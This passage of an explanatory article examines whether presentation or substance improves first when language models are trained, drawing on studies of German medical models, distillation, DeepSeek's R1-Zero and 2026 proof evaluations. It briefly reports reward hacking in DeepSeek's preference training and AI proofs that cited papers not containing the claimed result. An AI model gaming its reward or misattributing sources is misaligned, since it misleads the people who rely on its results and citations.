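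π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B)),

where ν sets how common ties are. If A has a quality of 2, B has a quality of 1 and ν is 1, then A wins 45% of the comparisons, B wins 23% and the rest are ties.

Doll and colleagues also used a measure that needed no judge. They counted how often each token appeared in a checkpoint's answers and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the proportions with those in the original model's answers. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 bit if the two sets of answers share no tokens. If the original model used only two words, equally often, and the checkpoint used them in a ratio of three to one, it would be about 0.05 bits. The divergence measures how far a model's choice of words has moved, but not whether its answers have improved.

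### Preference levels off before exam scores

The table gives the 90% point for each measure, leaving out curves that were too noisy to fit.

| Measure | Median 90% point (billions of tokens) | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's preference | 1.7 | 8 of 8 |
| Shift in word choice | 1.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 | 6 of 8 |

The judge's preference had made nearly all of its gain after 18% of the run and exam accuracy after 37%, so presentation improved faster. The lead is smaller than it might seem from these figures, because on a curve that reaches 90% of its gain at 3.5 billion tokens, the exam score has already made 67% of its gain by 1.7 billion tokens.

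The judge's preference levelled off even though it could evidently detect some of the later gains in knowledge when asked about them. Its separate marks for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but its marks for factuality kept rising until the end of training. The factuality marks also closely followed each model's exam curves, although the exams did not involve the judge. The gains in knowledge seem to have had little effect on which answer the judge preferred.

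In the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, factuality gained more points than any other aspect over the whole run, which suggests that knowledge caught up with style. This did not happen in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Its exam score ended slightly below where it began, although the judge's preference for its answers ended about 13 percentage points above parity, calculated from the published gain per unit of computation. It is unclear why the judge preferred them, since the marks for all five aspects hardly moved.

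Doll and colleagues also tested the models on 180 German prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Only the two models with the clearest exam gains finished with better scores than their original versions. The larger, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, improved from about 0.155 to about 0.18, mostly late in training. Three of the four Qwen3 models finished below their starting scores. Doll and colleagues infer that the physicians' criteria reward facts more than style. But the criteria also reward caution and knowing when to refuse, which continued pretraining does not teach, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks facts.

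### How firm the difference is

Only six models have usable curves for both preference and exams, and preference levelled off first in five of them. Doll and colleagues report p = 0.11 for a simple count, which is the chance of getting at least five heads in six tosses of a fair coin. A test that also uses the sizes of the differences gives p = 0.06. Six models could hardly have given strong evidence, since the second test would have given p = 0.03 even if all six had agreed.

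The date for any single model is also uncertain. The table gives the dates in billions of tokens, with 95% intervals in brackets, for the Qwen3 models with usable curves for both measures.

| Qwen3 model | 90% point, preference | 90% point, exams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) | 6.3 (3.8 to 13.7) |
| 4 billion weights | 2.2 (1.6 to 3.0) | 4.4 (2.4 to 9.1) |
| 8 billion weights | 1.9 (0.8 to 5.3) | 2.6 (1.6 to 4.5) |

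For the smallest model, the upper end of the exam interval extends past the end of training. The 8-billion-weight model may not belong among the five, because its final checkpoint scored slightly below the original model on preference. Doll and colleagues call the result a consistent tendency, which seems right.

The measures have weaknesses too. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini as the judge because it agreed well with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 100 pairs of answers, but no clinician checked either model's judgments. They cite *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) for the concern that model judges favour style over facts. That study used prompts that make a model rewrite an answer in another style, for example with as few different words as possible, while leaving any factual errors in place. Machine translation of the prompts and exam questions may also have affected the scores.

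All eight models are from the Qwen family, so other models might behave differently. The earlier study included two Mistral models, but tested them only before and after training. With continued pretraining and merging, the average exam score of the 24-billion-weight Mistral model rose from 71.9% to 74.9%, yet a model judge preferred the original's answers. So a model can gain knowledge while its answers become less appealing. After training, the smaller Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12, but the judge still preferred it to the original, so the judge's preference clearly depends on more than polish.

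### Why fluent models show the lead again

These models already knew grammar and a good deal of medicine. In the earlier study, the original Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 59% on the exams. Their style still adjusted to the new field faster than their knowledge grew. The order in which models learn therefore does not seem to depend on starting from nothing, and style can get ahead of knowledge again in a specialist field after knowledge has caught up in general text.

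The linear network of Saxe and colleagues suggests why a model might pick up style more readily than facts. The vocabulary and phrasing of German medical writing recur throughout the 7.3 million pages, whereas a particular drug interaction may appear on only a handful, so adjusting style lowers the loss more often than learning any one fact. The model has also already learned most of the words and only has to change how often it uses them. Doll and colleagues did not test this explanation, which could be done by making selected facts as common as the phrasing.

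The danger is greatest in short training runs. If a hospital stopped training when the judge's preference levelled off, its model would sound like a medical specialist but would not yet have learned all it could from the text. Doll and colleagues therefore advise against using such preferences alone to decide when a model is ready.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

A similar gap had appeared three years earlier, when many developers trained small models on the outputs of larger ones. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

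The resemblance was largely stylistic. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Share of answers | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list where ChatGPT's has one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary where ChatGPT's has one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
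| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-weight model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-weight model. ChatGPT scored 31%. The lead is a difference in the level reached, and more data of the same kind did not close it.

The fall may be partly due to how the models present their answers. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to answer in conversational paragraphs can lose points for facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the style of the conversations conflicts with that of the tests. When they trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. The models may have learned facts from these examples, or only how to give short answers.

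Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's knowledge, and that brief training afterwards mostly teaches the model to use that knowledge. The German models fit this view fairly well, since they trained on more than 60 times as much text as the ChatGPT imitators and most of them improved on their exams.

### What models have learned from stronger ones since

In a now common form of distillation, developers train a smaller model (the student) on the reasoning of a stronger one (the teacher). Some experiments with this method have again found a gap between style and knowledge. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with fewer than 1 billion weights learned to write better summaries from a teacher that reasons step by step than from one that does not, but their summaries were no more faithful to the source text. They passed the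 faithfulness check 73.1% of the time, against 77.8% for students of the other teacher, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) argues that student models treat the teacher's long reasoning as a style to copy. The abstract in the conference proceedings covers 14 models. The teacher models' effort correlated with how hard people find a problem (0.64). This correlation collapsed in the students, although they had learned to write at length.

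However, training a model to imitate a style can also improve its answers. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) found that successful solutions by DeepSeek's R1 model regularly contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check", which mark a change of direction. They then prompted GPT-4o, a model without specialised reasoning training, to write solutions in this style, and trained student models on about 18,000 of them. These models approached, and sometimes matched, the maths and science scores of student models trained on R1's own solutions.

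Even solutions altered to reach wrong answers raised the students' scores above those of the original models. In reasoning, style is partly a method, since a model that writes "Let me check" may go on to check. The students also wrote much longer answers, which may explain some of the gain. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student's choice of words closely resembled R1's, and suggests that this way of reasoning may be more effective. Hu, Lu and colleagues obtained notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

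*The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that answers polished by a stronger model often received higher quality scores, but small models trained on them could end up worse at maths than if they had trained on their own answers. The proposed reason is that the stronger model's style is harder for a small model to learn.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated facts from the skill of combining them. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given each next token. The facts were entries in random tables that turn two digits into a third, so a model could only memorise them. The skill was combining several look-ups in a branching order, which the student had to do after practising only straight chains.

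Student models whose teacher had learned new tables answered only 13% of single look-ups in those tables correctly. Students whose teacher had mastered branching solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that neither teacher nor student had seen in training, compared with less than 1% without such a teacher. Reasoning therefore passed from teacher to student much more readily than facts. On chains that used the new tables, the students kept the step-by-step format perfectly but got most look-ups wrong.

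The reason lies in how the training compares the two models' probabilities. The usual measure, reverse KL, weights each difference by the student's own probability:

reverse KL = sum of P(student) × log[P(student)/P(teacher)].

Forward KL weights the mismatch on each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. Tang and Yang explain that reverse KL barely penalises a student for leaving out a fact it does not know. The penalty can be large, but the push towards the right answer is small. Suppose there are two possible digits, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The reverse KL is then about 4.6 nats, but forward KL pushes the student towards the right digit about 86 times as hard. Under reverse KL, as in the linear network, something barely present in the model grows slowly.

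When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. The training method was thus largely responsible for the shortage of facts. Student models trained on their own answers instead of the teacher's improved mainly on the multistep problems.

Tang and Yang tested only reverse KL on real questions. One student was trained by a teacher that could answer 809 questions about 2026, but the student's score on them fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Another student, trained by a maths teacher, improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on competition problems, a modest gain of 13 problems out of 201. Nobody has yet shown that forward KL would have taught the first student the missing facts about 2026.

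## Reinforcement learning that raised reasoning scores while the text became harder to read

The German medical models and the imitators of ChatGPT learned by predicting text that others had written, and their style improved faster or further than their knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. What the model gets better at therefore depends on how its answers are scored.

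R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, became much better at maths while its text was hard to read. The company described the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero is a possible counterexample to the idea that presentation always stays ahead of substance.

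### A reward for the right answer

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. In the prompt, they asked only for some reasoning followed by an answer, each between its own pair of markers.

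The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. For accuracy, a maths answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and code had to pass a set of tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

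advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 use the markers correctly. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A right answer has the same advantage whether it is in clear English or switches between English and Chinese, while a clear explanation that ends in an arithmetic slip has −0.58. If the right answers in a group happen to mix languages, training reinforces the mixing along with the maths.

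The objective also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, which might have preserved the original style. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Because the reference moved along with the model over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the drift but not keep the model near its starting point.

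### Better maths, worse prose

During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also became much longer, and words that mark reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the late improvement came from allowing longer answers, since scores and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

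Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read, and report that it occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The model's summary for the user gave only the final answer, so a reader who wanted to know why the answer was right had to work through the reasoning.

DeepSeek had also trained the same base model in the usual way, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make the chatbot DeepSeek-V3. The table compares the two, then shows the stages that led to the more readable DeepSeek-R1. Scores on AIME and CNMO, a Chinese maths olympiad, are the percentage of problems solved. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another model, GPT-4 Turbo, picks the better of two answers to each open-ended request.

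| Model | AIME | CNMO | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 70.0 | 85.5 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, after a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, after 800,000 further examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

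R1-Zero solved about twice as many competition problems as DeepSeek-V3, but the judge gave its answers much lower preference scores. These scores are only a rough measure of presentation, because the judge saw just the final summary, which was almost empty for R1-Zero, and many of the requests were for writing, which its reinforcement learning had not covered.

### Making the text readable again

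According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek went back to the fluent base model and trained it on rewritten versions of R1-Zero's solutions instead of repairing R1-Zero. The developers kept solutions that were correct and reasonably readable, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, translated reasoning that mixed languages into the language of the question, and added a short explanation for the user. People checked the results.

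The drop from 77.9 to 59.0 on AIME therefore does not mean that a model forgot some of its maths. The new model had begun at 15.6 and learned from only a few thousand examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0, this time with an additional reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the right language / all words in the reasoning.

An English answer with 150 Chinese words among 1,000 would earn 0.85 for language, on top of its reward for being correct. Mixing languages now reduced the total reward, but by much less than a wrong answer did.

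DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with it the model kept to one language throughout. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Because only the reward differed between the two runs, this is the best evidence in the paper that unrewarded qualities of the text can decay and that a reward can preserve them. However, the test covered only one model and one quality, and text in a single language can still be hard to follow.

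Some of the model's reasoning was still chaotic after the first round of reinforcement learning. When the developers used the model to generate about 600,000 further training examples, they discarded text with mixed languages or long paragraphs. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole collection.

The last stage added a reward for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer, and this reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning. Preference scores improved much more than math scores, with Arena-Hard rising from 75.6 to 92.3 and AIME by less than two points. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws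 in the reward. In one such run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Training that rewards how answers appear can therefore make a model worse at solving problems, much as rewarding only results made R1-Zero's text harder to read.

The finished R1 is readable and roughly as good as R1-Zero on AIME, so good reasoning did not require text that was hard to read. R1-Zero did better on the Chinese olympiad (88.1 to 78.8) and on a test of graduate-level science (75.8 to 71.5), but the models differ in too many ways to attribute these gaps to readability.

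### Norwegian that stayed fluent without a reward

Text does not always get worse when nobody rewards its quality. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way to train a Norwegian chatbot. Human-written Norwegian examples of good answers are scarce, so developers usually train on machine translations from English, which tend to sound slightly foreign.

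The researchers started with a model already pretrained on a lot of Norwegian text and briefly trained it on 1,000 English conversations so that it would respond to requests. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored them for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency. For comparison, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on a copy of the same starting model, with machine-translated answers to the same prompts.

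Five native speakers then compared answers from the two models for fluency. Counting ties as half, they preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 67.5% of comparisons, although they rated about a third of the pairs equally fluent. They also preferred it to its own judge in 91.8% of comparisons, so it had evidently not learned its good Norwegian from the judge.

To track fluency during training, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic scorer from corrected essays by language learners and from Norwegian sentences translated into English and back. When the native speakers had a clear preference, the scorer matched it 85.5% of the time. In a run with a larger judge, the score rose from 87.5% to about 93% within 50 steps and stayed there. The early rise came mostly from the model no longer answering in English, as it sometimes had after the English conversations, rather than from better Norwegian.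 Fine-tuning on the translated answers lowered fluency, and that model finished at 85.7%.

The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%. The resulting models all scored between 92% and 94%, with almost no correlation between a judge's fluency and its model's. But when they translated the 1,000 initial conversations into Norwegian, the final score fell from 94.2% to 91.0%. The scorer is a further-trained version of the same Norwegian model that it evaluates, so it may favour that model's habits, although the human comparisons support the same conclusion.

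Samuel and colleagues think fluency survived because the model trained only on its own answers, which were fluent from the start. R1-Zero also trained only on its own answers, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The Norwegian judge read the whole answer and might have marked down confused text without being told to, whereas R1-Zero's reward depended almost entirely on the result. The Norwegian training also penalised distance from the original model, while R1-Zero's reference model was repeatedly updated. And R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning for each problem, which leaves much more room for odd habits than a short reply does. Neither study tested which of these differences matters most.

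Rewards can also improve readability without targeting it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training models only to write reasoning that really leads to their answers raised the reasoning's readability by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4, according to a model acting as judge. People and models can probably follow reasoning more easily if each step contributes to the answer.

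*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly attributes much of the readability of current models' reasoning to side effects of their training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B writes condensed reasoning because its training favoured efficiency, and this condensed style affects how much weaker models can learn from it. The paper suggests rewarding correctness and readability together.

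After pretraining, whether presentation or substance improves first depends largely on the training signal. Imitating good answers tends to improve style first, as it did in models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Rewarding correct results improves reasoning but may let the prose become harder to read, and a reward based on preferences improves presentation quickly.

### What R1-Zero already knew

R1-Zero was already fluent when its reinforcement learning began, so it did not learn substance before presentation. It could mix English and Chinese only because it had learned both in pretraining. During reinforcement learning it lost some of the presentation it already had. That loss is not evidence about whether a network learning from scratch picks up presentation or substance first, so it doesn't contradict the finding that presentation comes first in pretraining.

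The method may even require this order. A network with random weights would almost certainly get all 16 answers to a maths problem wrong, so their rewards would be equal, no answer would have an advantage, and the network would learn nothing from the problem. A model has to be able to write an intelligible solution, at least occasionally, before it can learn from rewards for correct answers.

Some of R1-Zero's reasoning ability came from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of maths and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. If the base model's score of 15.6% were its chance of solving each problem, at least one of 16 attempts would be right 93% of the time. Real problems vary a great deal, so some would get many right answers and others none, but the calculation shows that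 a model with a low score can still produce many correct answers for reinforcement learning to select.

R1-Zero is still a counterexample to one version of the claim, that a finished model's answers must be better presented than they are correct. It wrote fluently but got most competition problems wrong before reinforcement learning, and afterward it got most of them right in text that people found hard to read. Fluency's lead over correctness can therefore disappear, and perhaps reverse, after pretraining.

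### Correct proofs in 2026

Models have improved so much at maths since R1-Zero that researchers now compare the quality of their correct proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) does this with 382 difficult competition problems at high-school level. It compares two models only on problems that both solved with a complete argument, so a model cannot gain from elegant but incorrect proofs.

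One of their measures is conciseness. A strong model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and the researchers divide the original length by the shortened length. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average ratio is 3.5, equivalent to a 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words. To measure how easy the proofs are to follow, a judge model decides which of two proofs uses simpler ideas and fewer difficult connections. The researchers turned all these comparisons into ratings, with higher ratings for models that win more often.

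| Model | Problems solved | Conciseness rating | Ease-of-following rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 1182 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1215 |

The most accurate models also wrote some of the best proofs, but across all 13 models the correlation between accuracy and either measure was only between 0.2 and 0.4. With so few models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance. The models differed little in how easy their proofs were to follow. Even for the two models furthest apart, the judge would prefer the easier one to follow only about 65% of the time.

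Petrov and colleagues point out that conciseness is not always a virtue, because a student may need steps that an expert can fill in. For example, *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) compares human and machine proofs of the same problems. Some human proofs were more compact or neater, but one machine proof was easier to follow because it gave more detail.

Models also solved fewer problems when asked for shorter proofs. A strongly worded request lowered the median model's solve rate by 10.9 percentage points and the worst affected model's by 31.7, mostly because the models skipped steps that the proof needed. A milder request lowered the median model's rate by 5.5 points. Requests for easier proofs lowered it by only 1.8 points, but they also changed the ratings much less. Readability and correctness are therefore partly separate, but improving one can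 still harm the other.

Petrov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with wrong and incomplete solutions included. Ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight. Wrong solutions were often short and simple, so they looked better than correct ones. Judging proofs by presentation alone would therefore favour weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B judged both correctness and ease of following and was also one of the models compared, which is a weakness of the study.

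Research mathematics is harder to judge, and the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set unpublished problems for AI systems. In the second batch, in June 2026, referees gave each solution a single rating, from essentially flawless to rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026), so the ratings cannot separate clarity from correctness. The referees' comments are more informative. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some attributed a key result to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain it.

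*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) suggests that models do this because routine steps recur in their training text and new ideas do not. If so, common patterns still have an advantage over rare ones in models that can solve research problems. But nobody has tested this explanation, and a model may also gloss over a hard step because it cannot prove it.

The third batch, in October 2026, had separate scores for correctness and exposition. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that thirty experts reviewed solutions from five systems to ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on correctness for nine problems but received full marks for exposition on only four submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on correctness for seven. The gap between ProofCouncil's correctness and exposition is probably smaller than it looks, because a solution could pass on correctness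 with small errors, but its exposition had to be flawless to get full marks.

These comparisons all use finished systems, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the explanations harder to read, as it did in DeepSeek's experiments, or whether the explanations were never very clear. To find out, researchers would need to score the same model's proofs for correctness and readability at checkpoints throughout its reinforcement learning.
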